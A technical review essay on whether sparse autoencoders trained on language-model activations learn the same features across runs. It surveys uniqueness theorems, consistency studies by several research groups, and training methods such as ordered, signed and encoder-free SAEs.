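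Real SAEs can't be trained on enough data to reach these counts. With 16,384 features and $k = 64$, there are more than $10^{180}$ possible sets, and a billion tokens can use at most a billion of them. Garfinkle and Hillar show that far fewer sets have to appear in the data, and that $N$ well-chosen ones are always enough. In the toy case, their theorem requires 1,121 samples on each of 16 sets, or 17,936 in total. Song and colleagues had more samples than that, but spread them too thinly over the 560 sets to meet this requirement. For a real SAE, the number of samples required per set is still astronomical.

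These theorems therefore don't establish whether a language model's activations determine a single dictionary. Real activations may well have enough structure that identifying the dictionary takes far fewer samples than in the worst case.

### How much error is too much

The uniqueness theorem also assumes zero error, but real SAEs have errors well above zero. The GPT-2 SAEs with $k = 64$ in the previous section left 11% of the variance unexplained. Nelson and colleagues scaled the activations of Pythia-160M to length 1, and their TopK SAEs with $k = 40$ had an average squared error of 0.166.

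If an activation of length 1 were made of 40 equally strong features at right angles, each feature would account for 0.025 of the squared length. An error of 0.166 would then be like leaving out six or seven of the 40 features. Two runs could leave out different features and still have the same error.

Garfinkle and Hillar extend the uniqueness theorem to data with noise. If the reconstruction error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every sample, and $\varepsilon$ is below a limit that depends on the dictionary, then each recovered feature is off by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. They give an example to show why the limit is needed. Two features are at right angles, and some samples consist of one of them alone at strength 1. A rival dictionary can replace both features with their average, which misses each by 0.71, and leave the freed position empty. If errors of that size are acceptable,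 a dictionary that merges the two features is acceptable too.

Similar features are even easier to merge: if two have a cosine similarity of 0.9, their average is only 0.22 away from each. Weak features are also easy to merge, because the error shrinks in proportion to their strength. A dictionary can therefore satisfy the spark condition by a wide margin and still be far from unique at realistic levels of error.

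### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues define identifiability so that it covers codes as well as dictionaries. Take two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same source, with dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ and codes $z(x)$ and $z'(x)$. The SAE is nearly identifiable if some reordering of the features $\Pi$, which may also flip their signs, gives

$$\|z(x) - \Pi z'(x)\| \le \epsilon_z \quad \text{and} \quad \|A - A'\Pi^{\top}\| \le \epsilon_A$$

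where the first inequality must hold for almost every input $x$. The definition doesn't mention true features, so researchers can test it on real activations. If two runs differ, at least one of them has missed the true features, assuming there are any.

Any two SAEs satisfy the definition if the tolerances $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_A$ are large enough, at least when the activations are bounded, so satisfying it is informative only when the tolerances are small. The definition also compares the results of training, so when two SAEs fail it, we can't tell from that alone whether training fell short or several dictionaries are equally good.

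The definition has separate conditions for codes and dictionaries because runs that learn the same dictionary can still give a point different codes. Combining the two dictionaries for the plane gives one with eight features. If every run learns exactly these eight, the matched similarity is 1. But one encoder can write a point of length 1 at 20 degrees with the features at 0 and 90 degrees, at strengths 0.94 and 0.34. Another can use the features at 45 and 315 degrees, at strengths 0.91 and 0.42. Both codes reconstruct the point exactly with two active features, and they have no active feature in common.

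Theorem 3.2 in the paper by Nelson and colleagues generalizes this. It states that there is a dictionary with ambiguous features such that, for any continuous $k$-sparse encoder that uses them, a second encoder stays within the same error tolerance but activates different features on some inputs. The proof constructs such a dictionary by placing four features in one plane, so that either of two pairs can represent any point there. This violates the spark condition, which would guarantee that an exactly reconstructed activation has only one $k$-sparse code.

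The theorem shows that such a dictionary exists, but not that SAEs learn one. In the construction, all features lie in a $k$-dimensional space, so with $k = 40$ and 768-dimensional activations, the dictionary could not reconstruct most of what a language model represents.

Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 features on Pythia-160M and found a matched similarity of 0.81 between runs. They then compared which features were active on the same token, dividing the number active in both runs by the number active in either. The average was 0.40, which corresponds to about 23 shared features out of the 40 active in each run. Some of this disagreement must come from the dictionaries, since a matched similarity of 0.81 is compatible with many poor matches. But someone who saw only the 0.81 would probably expect the active features to overlap more than they do.

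### Why low error is not enough

A dictionary with low error must cover the subspaces that contain the data, but low error doesn't determine which vectors within those subspaces become features. The clearest case is data that fill a plane evenly, where infinitely many equally good dictionaries have zero error. The same happens within a larger dictionary if two features are only active together. Any other pair of vectors that spans the same plane as those two features will then reconstruct the data just as well, provided that coefficients can take either sign.

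Nelson and colleagues therefore need several more conditions to prove that two SAEs with low error have nearly the same dictionary and codes. Features must appear in combinations varied enough that, for each feature, some two combinations share only that feature. Within each combination, the features' strengths must vary independently enough to fill out its subspace. The features in any two combinations, taken together, must also be close enough to right angles to one another. While checking their proof with Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, Nelson and colleagues found that their original condition on strengths was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

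The proof also requires the error to be below a limit that real SAEs far exceed. Even if the other conditions held as well as possible, with all jointly active features exactly at right angles, an SAE with $k = 40$ and activations of length 1 would need an error below about 0.007 on every activation. A squared error of 0.166 corresponds to an error of about 0.41, roughly 60 times the limit. This condition is again sufficient but not necessary, so SAEs with larger errors may still agree, but the theorem wouldn't explain why.

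### Evidence for each cause

Artificial data can isolate failures of the SAE, because the true dictionary is known. Nelson and colleagues generated 768-dimensional data from a single dictionary of 4,096 random features, but ordinary TopK SAEs failed to find it, and agreement across runs was only 0.61. The coefficients in the data took both signs, so an ordinary TopK SAE needed two opposite features for each true one and had only half as many as it needed. Allowing negative coefficients raised agreement to 0.94. When they also replaced the encoder with one that refines its code in five steps, and added a penalty that had made little difference by itself, the squared error fell from 0.318 to 0.001 and agreement rose to 0.999.

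Song and colleagues produced the opposite case by giving SAEs 160 features for data with only 80 true ones. The SAEs scored 0.95 on recovering the true features, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. They attribute the gap to the surplus, since several learned vectors can match one true feature almost equally well, and different runs learn different ones. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the recovery score includes only the 80 learned features paired with true ones, while the agreement score includes all 160. If the 80 recovered features agreed at 0.90, an average of 0.64 among the other 80 would give 0.77 overall.

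So even definite true features don't guarantee a single best dictionary, because the dictionary also has to be the right size. Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee extends to dictionaries that are too large, but when $k$ is 2 or more, each surplus feature removes at least one true feature from it. With 80 surplus features and 80 true ones, the guarantee covers none of the true features, although the SAEs of Song and colleagues still recovered most of them.

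A dictionary too small to represent every true feature can also represent different selections of them. With 80 learned features for 800 equally common true ones, recovery was 0.75 and agreement between runs was 0.60. When all true features are equally common, there is little reason to represent one selection over another, but differences in frequency can provide a reason. When Song and colleagues made some groups of true features more common than others, a group twice as common as another received about 2.6 times as many learned features, and the SAEs recovered the more common groups better.

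On real activations, the causes of disagreement are much harder to tell apart. The five-step encoder that nearly eliminated disagreement on artificial data also gave the lowest error on Pythia-160M, 0.148 compared with 0.166 for TopK. But its runs agreed slightly less than TopK's, with a matched similarity of 0.80 and an overlap in active features of 0.38. The same happened with DINOv2, an image model. If runs disagreed only because they fell short of one best dictionary, lower error should bring more agreement.

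Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement mostly to optimization. If they are right, a better dictionary exists but training doesn't find it. Their results could be explained equally well by a more flexible encoder, which can make many different dictionaries work. Comparing the errors of individual runs would help if one run were clearly better than the others. Equal errors would prove little, because two runs can stop equally far short of the same best dictionary.

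## The argument for making consistency a priority

Researchers may have practical reasons to want runs to agree even if they can't yet tell why runs disagree, and Song and colleagues set out these reasons in detail. They define consistency as independent runs with the same data and architecture reliably converging to dictionaries that differ only in the order and scale of their features. They also mention looser standards, such as requiring only that the features span the same subspace, but leave them to future work. The unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 fail the strict standard but would come much closer to passing the subspace standard.

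### What the 2025 and 2026 versions ask for

In the 2025 version, a position paper, Song and colleagues ask researchers to treat consistency as an essential criterion for evaluating SAEs and as an active research priority. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ask for less in the later version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, which appeared at ACL, a large conference on language processing. They keep the word "prioritize" in the title, but in the abstract they argue only that papers should report consistency as a standard measurement alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

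The 2026 abstract is more careful in two other ways. It limits the theoretical support to "the idealized setting of TopK SAEs", which the 2025 abstract did not. It also drops "strongly" from the earlier claim that consistency "strongly correlates" with how similar the features' explanations are. Both abstracts report the same main result, a matched similarity of about 0.80.

Asking researchers to measure consistency is easier to defend than asking them to prioritize it. Someone who thinks that several dictionaries are equally good can still want to know how far two runs differ, and finding out takes one extra training run. Making consistency a priority suggests that researchers should sometimes accept a worse result on another metric to get it.

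Neither request involves forcing runs to agree. Song and colleagues stress that they reached 0.80 through the choice of architecture and settings, "without explicit alignment mechanisms". But they list as an open question whether "explicit consistency regularizers", extra terms in the loss that reward agreement, would help.

### Findings should replicate

The first argument is that science depends on reproducible results. If each run gives a different dictionary, other researchers will have trouble replicating explanations of features or of circuits, which are groups of features that carry out a computation together.

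Suppose a team reports that one feature makes a model refuse harmful requests. A second team with a copy of the dictionary can repeat every step and should get the same numbers, so releasing one fixed dictionary is enough for that kind of check. But the second team would also reproduce any accident of the original training run. To test whether the result depends on the run, they need to search a dictionary from an independent run for a matching feature or a combination of features that has the same effect.

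This argument supports reporting agreement, preferably for the particular features behind a finding. An average agreement of 0.80 doesn't help if the refusal feature's best match has a cosine similarity of 0.3. The argument also somewhat supports choosing settings by agreement, because the second team is then more likely to find the feature. It gives less support to training the runs to match each other, because if the second run learned its features partly from the first, finding the refusal feature again would no longer be an independent check.

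### Labels should be reusable

Song and colleagues point out that if features change between runs, researchers have to interpret the dictionary again each time. In Paulo and Belrose's 32,768-feature SAEs, 42% of features were shared between runs, which leaves about 19,000 without a label from the earlier run. A language model can write the new explanations, which reduces the burden, but work that people do by hand, such as checking a doubtful explanation or tracing a circuit, takes more effort to repeat.

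A fixed dictionary solves this problem better than consistent training does. Once someone has labelled a released dictionary, the labels stay valid for everyone who uses it. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, lets researchers share labels in this way.

The difficulty comes when researchers change the model, the layer, the width or the data and need a new dictionary. Song and colleagues' definition of consistency doesn't cover these cases, because it applies only to runs with the same data and architecture, where researchers have the least reason to retrain.

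The score is still useful as a rough upper limit on how many labels will carry over. If few carry over when only the seed changes, it would be surprising if more did when the width changes as well. But a high score doesn't guarantee that labels will still apply after a change of width or data. To show how many do, a developer could report the overlap between the old release and the new one. Starting the new training from the old weights would probably also preserve many labels, though it wouldn't make independent runs more consistent.

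### Features from private data

Song and colleagues argue that a feature found in several runs deserves more trust, because it is less likely to be an accident of one run's starting weights. This would matter if, for example, a hospital trained an SAE on a model's activations for patient records and published the dictionary with explanations of the features, since outsiders couldn't check the explanations against the records.

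A single fixed dictionary doesn't help the outsiders, who already have one and can't check it. Several dictionaries would help, because calculating matched similarity takes only the decoder vectors. If the hospital released the dictionaries from three runs, anyone could work out which features recur without seeing a patient record, although the vectors might still reveal something about the data.

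Recurrence rules out only some errors. If one record appears a thousand times in the data by mistake, every run may learn a feature for it. A matching vector also doesn't show that the published explanation of the feature is correct. This argument therefore supports reporting which individual features recur, but only if the runs are independent. A hospital that trained its runs to agree would have weaker evidence, even if its consistency score were higher.

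### Techniques that already assume stable features

Song and colleagues also argue that much existing work relies on features being consistent without checking that they are. Their clearest example is the search for canonical units, which are features that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. If two equally good runs give different features, neither set is unique. This argument is sound, but it matters only to people looking for canonical units. A fixed dictionary would not give them what they want, because it would be standard only by convention.

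Comparing dictionaries is a more common need. In feature stitching, researchers combine features from SAEs of different sizes to see what the larger one has learned that the smaller one lacks. Two SAEs of the same size can also lack each other's features, so the comparison needs a baseline. By Paulo and Belrose's measure, 58% of the features in one run would look new relative to another run that differed only in its seed. This is a good reason for any such study to report agreement between runs of the same size.

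SAEs can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose discuss a study that matched features between SAEs for neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the study's positive results probably depend on that. The matches may therefore partly reflect the shared starting point rather than the model.

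The argument is weaker for steering, where a researcher adds a feature's vector to the activations to change the model's behavior. Song and colleagues say that unstable features severely compromise the reliability of steering, removing biases and unlearning (making a model lose particular knowledge). But adding a given vector to a given model has the same effect whether or not another run would have found that vector, so a team that has tested a vector can keep using it. Inconsistency makes an equivalent vector harder to find if the team retrains the autoencoder, but keeping the same dictionary avoids this problem.

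### Results on language models

Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features and 500 million tokens. For each type, they tried a range of settings and kept the setting with the highest final matched similarity across three runs. TopK and BatchTopK scored highest, with TopK at about 0.80. BatchTopK was still improving after 250,000 training steps.

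They chose the settings using the consistency score itself, so 0.80 shows what careful selection can achieve but is weak evidence of what a typical TopK SAE would score. The result is still enough to support their claim that high consistency is attainable.

They select this way because reconstruction in a TopK SAE keeps improving as $k$ rises, so it can't be used to decide where to stop. They expect agreement to peak at an intermediate $k$. With too few active features, runs represent the same concepts inconsistently, and with too many, several choices of features work equally well. The GPT-2 results of Gerasimov and colleagues fit the falling side of such a peak, since the share of unstable features grew with $k$.

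Selecting by agreement alone would favour an L1 penalty, which gave the fewest unstable features in those results but also the worst reconstruction. Considering agreement together with reconstruction and sparsity, as the 2026 abstract recommends, makes that weakness visible.

The studies disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than L1 SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, found the reverse. Rarely active features may explain part of the disagreement. In Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs, more of the features were in the lowest frequency range, where they added almost nothing to the average. An SAE like that can score poorly overall even if its commonly active features agree well. Song and colleagues also scaled the L1 penalty by the length of each decoder vector instead of fixing that length.

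For TopK, Song and colleagues grouped the features by how often they fire and gave the mean cosine between matched features, with its standard deviation:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Cosine with matched feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 ± 0.280 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 ± 0.295 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 ± 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 ± 0.157 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 ± 0.087 |

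The first two rows contain 2,669 features that fire less than once in 18,000 tokens, too rarely for Lim and colleagues' study to include them. They agree less well than common features, but most of them are far from random.

Individual features vary widely around these averages. A mean of 0.742 with a standard deviation of 0.295 is roughly what we would get if two thirds of the features had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.33. A rare feature may therefore recur almost exactly or hardly at all. Some of those that hardly recur may have had too little training, since a feature that fires twice per million tokens fires only about a thousand times in 500 million.

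Song and colleagues then tested whether matched features also mean similar things. They had a language model write an explanation of each feature and rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the two explanations in a pair were. Each score is an average over 20 pairs:

| Cosine between matched features | Pairs | Similarity of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
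| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The scores rise steadily, which is good evidence that the cosine is related to meaning. But the last group contains 83% of all pairs and includes cosines well below the usual cutoff of 0.7. Only 20 pairs were sampled from that group, so the table can't show whether features with a cosine of 0.6 usually have the same meaning.

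### How 0.80 fits with 42%

Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of features were shared between runs on the same model. That percentage counts only features that passed their strict matching rule, whereas matched similarity gives partial credit to every pair.

The stricter count can't account for the whole difference, though. Paulo and Belrose's features had an average cosine of about 0.72 when the two matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 when they didn't. All shared features belong to the first group, so that group contains at least 42% of the dictionary. The overall average must then lie between

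$$0.42 \times 0.72 + 0.58 \times 0.33 \approx 0.49$$

and 0.72. Even by an average, their SAEs agreed less than those of Song and colleagues.

One can also estimate the count for Song and colleagues. If the pairs in the table above have an average cosine of 0.80, between 47% and 83% of them have a cosine over 0.7. Requiring the encoder vectors to match as well would lower the count by an unknown amount.

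The SAEs also differed. Paulo and Belrose used twice as many features, which lowered overlap in their experiments. They trained on the output of the sixth MLP, a block of neurons whose output the model adds to the residual stream, while Song and colleagues trained on the residual stream itself. In GPT-2, MLP features overlapped more between runs than residual-stream features, but Paulo and Belrose did not find this in Pythia. Paulo and Belrose also trained on 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as Song and colleagues, which should have raised agreement. But Song and colleagues had selected their settings for agreement. No experiment changes these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to the difference in results.

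### Four objections and their replies

Song and colleagues argue that a consistency of 0.80 is already high, and that even if features are only a useful way to divide up the activations, they are more useful when they are stable. They are responding to the view, which they attribute to Paulo and Belrose, that consistency is out of reach and features are only such a division.

The first part of the reply doesn't address Paulo and Belrose's main point, which is their doubt that any one set of features is the set the model truly uses. They also report that some settings give much more overlap than others, and a method could return the same dictionary every time even if several others were equally good. The 0.80 also comes from a small model. Paulo and Belrose's lowest overlap came from a model about 50 times larger, with eight times as many features in the SAE. The second part of the reply is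 better because it doesn't require a single correct dictionary.

Another objection is that interpretability can be good enough without perfect consistency, and that too much concern with stability could discourage exploration. Song and colleagues accept single runs for exploration, but say that claims about causes or safety need a defined and verified level of stability.

That is a reasonable line to draw, but such claims need different kinds of evidence. A researcher can test whether a vector causes a behaviour by adding it to the activations, without training a second SAE. Someone who concludes that a model has no feature for deception because none appears in the dictionary has much weaker evidence. Many of Paulo and Belrose's features appeared in only one of nine runs, so a feature's absence from one dictionary proves little. Song and colleagues call for measurable baselines, but they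 don't say what score would be high enough for a safety claim.

Song and colleagues argue that the stability of single features matters even to researchers who would rather study circuits and broader concepts, because circuits are suspect if their features change between runs. By a rough calculation, a circuit of ten features would reappear whole only about 6% of the time ($0.75^{10} \approx 0.06$) if each feature had an independent 75% chance of reappearing.

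But the circuit could still be present in the second run, if that run represents the same subspace with different vectors. The model's computation would then be the same, and only its description would have changed. The reply shows that researchers should repeat a circuit analysis with a second dictionary, but not that they have to make the features consistent first.

The last objection is that the field will settle on more consistent methods by itself. Song and colleagues reply that instability is still under-reported and that a deliberate effort would speed up the change, but they offer little evidence for this prediction. Several studies from 2026 report agreement between runs, which could be a result of such efforts or of the field's ordinary progress.

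A common standard would at least replace those studies' different matching rules. It would also have to require independent seeds, since otherwise a developer could raise the score by starting every run from the same weights.

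## Training methods that make runs agree

Starting two runs from the same weights makes them agree without improving either dictionary. Some methods for making independent runs agree favour one dictionary among several that reconstruct equally well. Others change the SAE so that fewer dictionaries are equally good, or so that training gets closer to the best one.

Four vectors at right angles reconstruct the evenly filled plane from earlier perfectly at any rotation. Rotating them together doesn't change their lengths or the angles between them, so a loss that depends only on reconstruction, lengths and angles is the same at every rotation. All but one of the losses in this section are of this kind, and they can lead independent runs to the same dictionary only if the data are uneven in some way.

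### Training runs side by side

The most direct method is Mutual Feature Regularization, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024. It trains several SAEs at the same time and rewards them for learning similar features. For two SAEs with dictionaries $A$ and $B$, a loss of this type has the general form

$$L = L_A + L_B - \lambda\, S(A,B)$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the ordinary losses, $S$ is some measure of similarity between the dictionaries and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

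On the evenly filled plane, the two SAEs would end at the same angle, but nothing determines which angle. A second team that trained its own pair would probably get SAEs that agreed with each other but not with the first team's. A fair test therefore has to compare SAEs from groups that were trained separately.

Joint training could still help if there is one best dictionary and single runs miss different parts of it. Features found by one SAE would then help the others find them, and agreement between separately trained groups should rise too. If it doesn't, Song and colleagues' objection that forced alignment treats the effect and not the cause applies in full.

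### Penalties on the weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, keeps the runs separate and penalizes large weights in the encoder and decoder. The L2 version adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \beta\,\big(\|W_{enc}\|_F^2 + \|W_{dec}\|_F^2\big)$$

If training also fixes every decoder vector at length 1, the decoder's part of the penalty is constant and only the encoder can shrink. For a feature with decoder vector $a$ and encoder weights $w$, the encoder needs $w \cdot a = 1$, ignoring biases, to return the right coefficient when the feature is active alone. Any $w = a + u$ with $u$ perpendicular to $a$ meets this condition and has squared length $1 + \|u\|^2$. The penalty therefore removes $u$ unless it improves reconstruction enough to offset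 the added penalty. This probably makes encoders less dependent on their starting weights.

The L2 penalty can't determine which directions the features take within the plane, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. The L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights, does change with rotation. It is 1 for a vector of length 1 along a coordinate axis and 1.41 for one halfway between two axes, so it favours features that line up with the axes, which are individual neurons. There may be a reason to favour the axes inside an MLP, but in the residual stream doing so looks more like a convention.

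On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the L2 penalty produced a core of features that matched closely across runs. Combining the penalty with decoder vectors of length 1 and tied initialization, which starts the encoder as a copy of the decoder, raised agreement sharply. For TopK SAEs on the language model Pythia-70M, a small L2 penalty raised the share of features common to three runs and roughly doubled the success rate of steering. Average interpretability scores hardly changed, but they better predicted which features would work for steering.

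The steering result suggests that the penalty does more than make the runs resemble each other. Still, the researcher adds the preference for small weights, and when several dictionaries reconstruct equally well, the penalty favors the one with the smallest weights.

### Putting the features in order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, start from the Matryoshka SAE. That design trains one dictionary so that several nested parts of it, such as the first 128 features, can each reconstruct the activations on their own. The early features therefore have to be broad, but the order within each group remains arbitrary. An Ordered SAE extends the requirement to every possible cut-off. With $z_{1:\ell}$ for the code after setting all but its first $\ell$ coefficients to zero, and leaving out the bias, the loss is

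$$L = \sum_{\ell=1}^{N} p_\ell\, \big\|x - W_{dec}\, z_{1:\ell}\big\|^2$$

where $p_\ell$ is the weight of each cut-off. The first feature contributes to every term and the last feature to only one, so the loss is lower when the features that explain most come first.

Wang and colleagues give a theorem stating that only the true dictionary, with its features ordered from most to least frequently active, minimizes the ordered loss. The theorem assumes that the activations are exact sums of at most $k$ features from that dictionary, with non-negative coefficients, and that the dictionary satisfies the spark condition.

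The first step of the proof is that a dictionary with the lowest ordered loss must also have zero error when all its features are available. The second step applies the uniqueness theorem for dictionary learning, which also requires sufficiently varied data and determines the dictionary except for the order and scale of its features. Fixed lengths and non-negative coefficients then determine the scale, and the frequencies determine the order.

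The uniqueness assumption therefore determines which features are learned, and it would do the same for an ordinary SAE with zero error. The ordered loss determines only their order. Matched similarity ignores order, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the ordered loss to raise that score.

The opening step of the proof also fails in simple cases. Suppose there are two true features with a cosine of 0.8, and each activation is one of them at strength 1, about half the time each. If $k = 1$ and both cut-offs have equal weight, the true dictionary has a squared error of 0.5 with one feature and 0 with two, so its ordered loss is 0.25. A dictionary whose first feature lies midway between the true ones has an error of 0.1 on every activation, even if its second feature never fires. Its ordered loss is 0.10, which is lower than the true dictionary's, so the theorem needs further assumptions.

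The ordered loss can therefore change a dictionary's content as well as its order, which would sometimes help runs agree. If the data fill a plane but stretch further in one direction, four vectors spaced at right angles reconstruct them perfectly however they are rotated, but the ordered loss is lowest when the first vector lies along the stretch. Independent runs could then reach the same dictionary, unlike separately trained pairs under Mutual Feature Regularization. Wang and colleagues build on a similar, older result for linear autoencoders with no more features than dimensions. Ordinary training of these autoencoders determines only a subspace, while the ordered loss identifies the principal components within it, provided the features are at right angles.

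The ordered objective picks one basis by a rule. Wang and colleagues similarly write that it "effectively selects a canonical basis", and they warn that a badly chosen order can suppress equally valid alternatives.

They tested the method on artificial data with 80 dimensions and 100 true features, five of them active at a time and some far more common than others. Each figure for agreement between runs is an average over all pairs of ten runs:

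| SAE type | Agreement between runs | Similarity to true features | Match with true order | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The match with the true order is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order. Unrelated dictionaries of this size would have a matched similarity of at most about 0.28.

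The low error of the Ordered SAEs surprised Wang and colleagues, since restricting the solution shouldn't improve reconstruction. The other SAEs probably stopped further from their own best solutions. In this experiment, Wang and colleagues also froze features one at a time during training, starting with the first, and found that this improved stability. The gain in agreement may therefore come as much from easier optimization as from the order itself. In a second test, on artificial data adapted from Song and colleagues with 16 dimensions and 32 features, the Ordered SAEs had higher error than the others and about the same agreement as the best of them.

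On Gemma-2 2B, Wang and colleagues trained nine runs of each type with 4,096 features and no freezing. The Ordered SAEs ordered their features much more similarly from run to run, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. Their early features also agreed more than those of the Matryoshka SAEs with random groups. This advantage in agreement disappeared between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features, and over the whole dictionary the Ordered SAEs agreed less than both Matryoshka types. Because the Ordered SAEs also reconstructed slightly worse, Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar errors. On Pythia-70M, the advantage over random groups ended at about 128 features, and Matryoshka SAEs with fixed groups agreed more than the Ordered ones.

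The late features probably agree poorly because they appear in few terms of the training loss and so get little training. An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this. They trained pairs of Ordered SAEs from the same starting weights on two different text collections, the Pile and Dolma. These pairs had a matched similarity of 0.8 and ordered their features almost identically. Wang and colleagues suspect that the late features had barely moved from their starting values, in which case much of the agreement came from the shared starting weights.

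### Signed features and angles close to 90 degrees

Nelson and colleagues try to make the solution better determined. Their identifiable SAE, or iSAE, modifies TopK in up to three ways.

The first modification is to keep the $k$ coefficients largest in absolute value and let them be negative. A single feature can then represent both a direction and its opposite.

The second is a regularizer that keeps features apart if they are active together. It comes from a condition called the approximate restricted isometry property. Take two independently chosen inputs, let $S$ be the set of features active on at least one of them, and let $A_S$ be the matrix of those features. The condition holds at level $\delta$ if, for every list $c$ of coefficients on $S$,

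$$(1-\delta)\,\|c\|^2 \;\le\; \|A_S\,c\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|c\|^2$$

At $\delta = 0$, the features in $S$ are at right angles. For any $\delta$ below 1, the inequality amounts to the spark condition with a safety margin, but only for combinations that occur in the data. This restriction matters because nobody could check every possible combination.

Theorem 3.6 of the paper connects the condition to agreement. Suppose two SAEs satisfy it at level $\delta$, have an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every input, and meet the requirements on varied combinations and strengths that the earlier section on uniqueness described. If $\varepsilon$ is also below a set limit, one can pair their features so that

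$$\|a_i - s_i\,a'_{\pi(i)}\| \;\le\; \frac{4\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}\left(1 + \frac{2}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}$$

Here $\pi$ is the pairing, $s_i$ is a sign and $\zeta$ measures how independently the strengths of jointly active features vary. A similar bound holds for the codes. Both bounds shrink to zero as the error does, but become useless as $\delta$ approaches 1. Agreement is therefore less sensitive to error when features are closer to perpendicular. Real SAEs far exceed the error limit, so the theorem is a reason to try the regularizer but doesn't guarantee it will work.

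Checking every pair of inputs would take too long, so Nelson and colleagues use one input at a time and let $S$ be the features with the $2k$ largest coefficients, which are the active ones and an equal number of runners-up. Their regularizer is equivalent to

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\;\sum_{j \in S,\, j \ne i} (a_i \cdot a_j)^2$$

This measure sums each feature's squared cosines with the others in the set, then averages the sums over the set. For 80 random vectors in 768 dimensions, it would be $79/768 \approx 0.10$. For SAEs with signed features on Pythia-160M, the regularizer lowered it from 0.183 to 0.114, so features that compete for the same inputs ended up almost as close to perpendicular as random vectors.

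The third modification is an encoder that works in five steps, starting from a code of zeros:

$$z^{(t)} = \text{AbsTopK}_k\big(M z^{(t-1)} + W_{enc}(x - b)\big)$$

AbsTopK selects coefficients by absolute value, and $M$ is a learned matrix that corrects each code using the previous one. For example, $M$ can lower a feature's coefficient because a similar feature is already active.

Nelson and colleagues added the modifications one after another. Each row of this table includes the changes in the rows above it for the same model:

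| Model | SAE | Squared error | Matched similarity | Overlap in active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| | + signed features | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| | + regularizer | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| | + five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| | + signed features | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| | + regularizer | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
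| | + five-step encoder | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

Signed features account for the whole gain in matched similarity. The comparison with TopK is slightly uneven, because 4,096 signed features can represent 8,192 directions. But the overlap in active features on Pythia-160M rose from 0.40 to 0.63, a large improvement in something SAE users notice directly.

The regularizer then lowered matched similarity slightly in both models. It is intended to affect the codes, where its results were mixed. Nelson and colleagues also calculated codes for each trained dictionary with a standard algorithm that selects features one at a time. On Pythia-160M, the regularizer raised the overlap between runs in these codes from 0.398 to 0.472, so the dictionary determined the codes better. However, the overlap in the codes from the SAE's own encoder fell. On DINOv2, overlap rose for both sets of codes.

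The regularizer may also pick a solution in some cases. Nelson and colleagues made one artificial dataset with clusters of similar true features. There, the regularizer raised agreement from 0.804 to 0.843, but it also raised the error from 0.303 to 0.319 and lowered $R(S)$ from 0.229 to 0.095. Adding the five-step encoder cut the error to 0.040 and returned $R(S)$ to 0.230. These lower-error dictionaries are probably closer to the true features. If so, the regularizer on its own had spread the learned features further apart than the true ones, and the runs agreed more because they shared that distortion.

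Another restriction requires every feature to lie in the convex hull of the data, meaning that each feature is a weighted average of actual activations. This improved agreement in earlier work that Nelson and colleagues cite, but Choi and colleagues could not get stable results with it in their settings.

### Solving for the code of each input

Choi and colleagues' method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), removes the encoder. It is based on the finding that much of the error in an SAE's codes comes from the encoder. Training uses those codes to update the dictionary, so poor codes can also lead to a poor dictionary.

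For each activation, ConSDL calculates the code by solving

$$\min_{z \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - b_{dec} - W_{dec}\,z\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

with 30 rounds of a standard algorithm called FISTA. The problem is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck in a second-best solution. Except in special cases, the dictionary alone then determines the code, whereas two encoders could learn to code the same input differently.

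The next step, called refitting, keeps the selected features and re-estimates their strengths without the L1 penalty to undo the shrinkage it causes.

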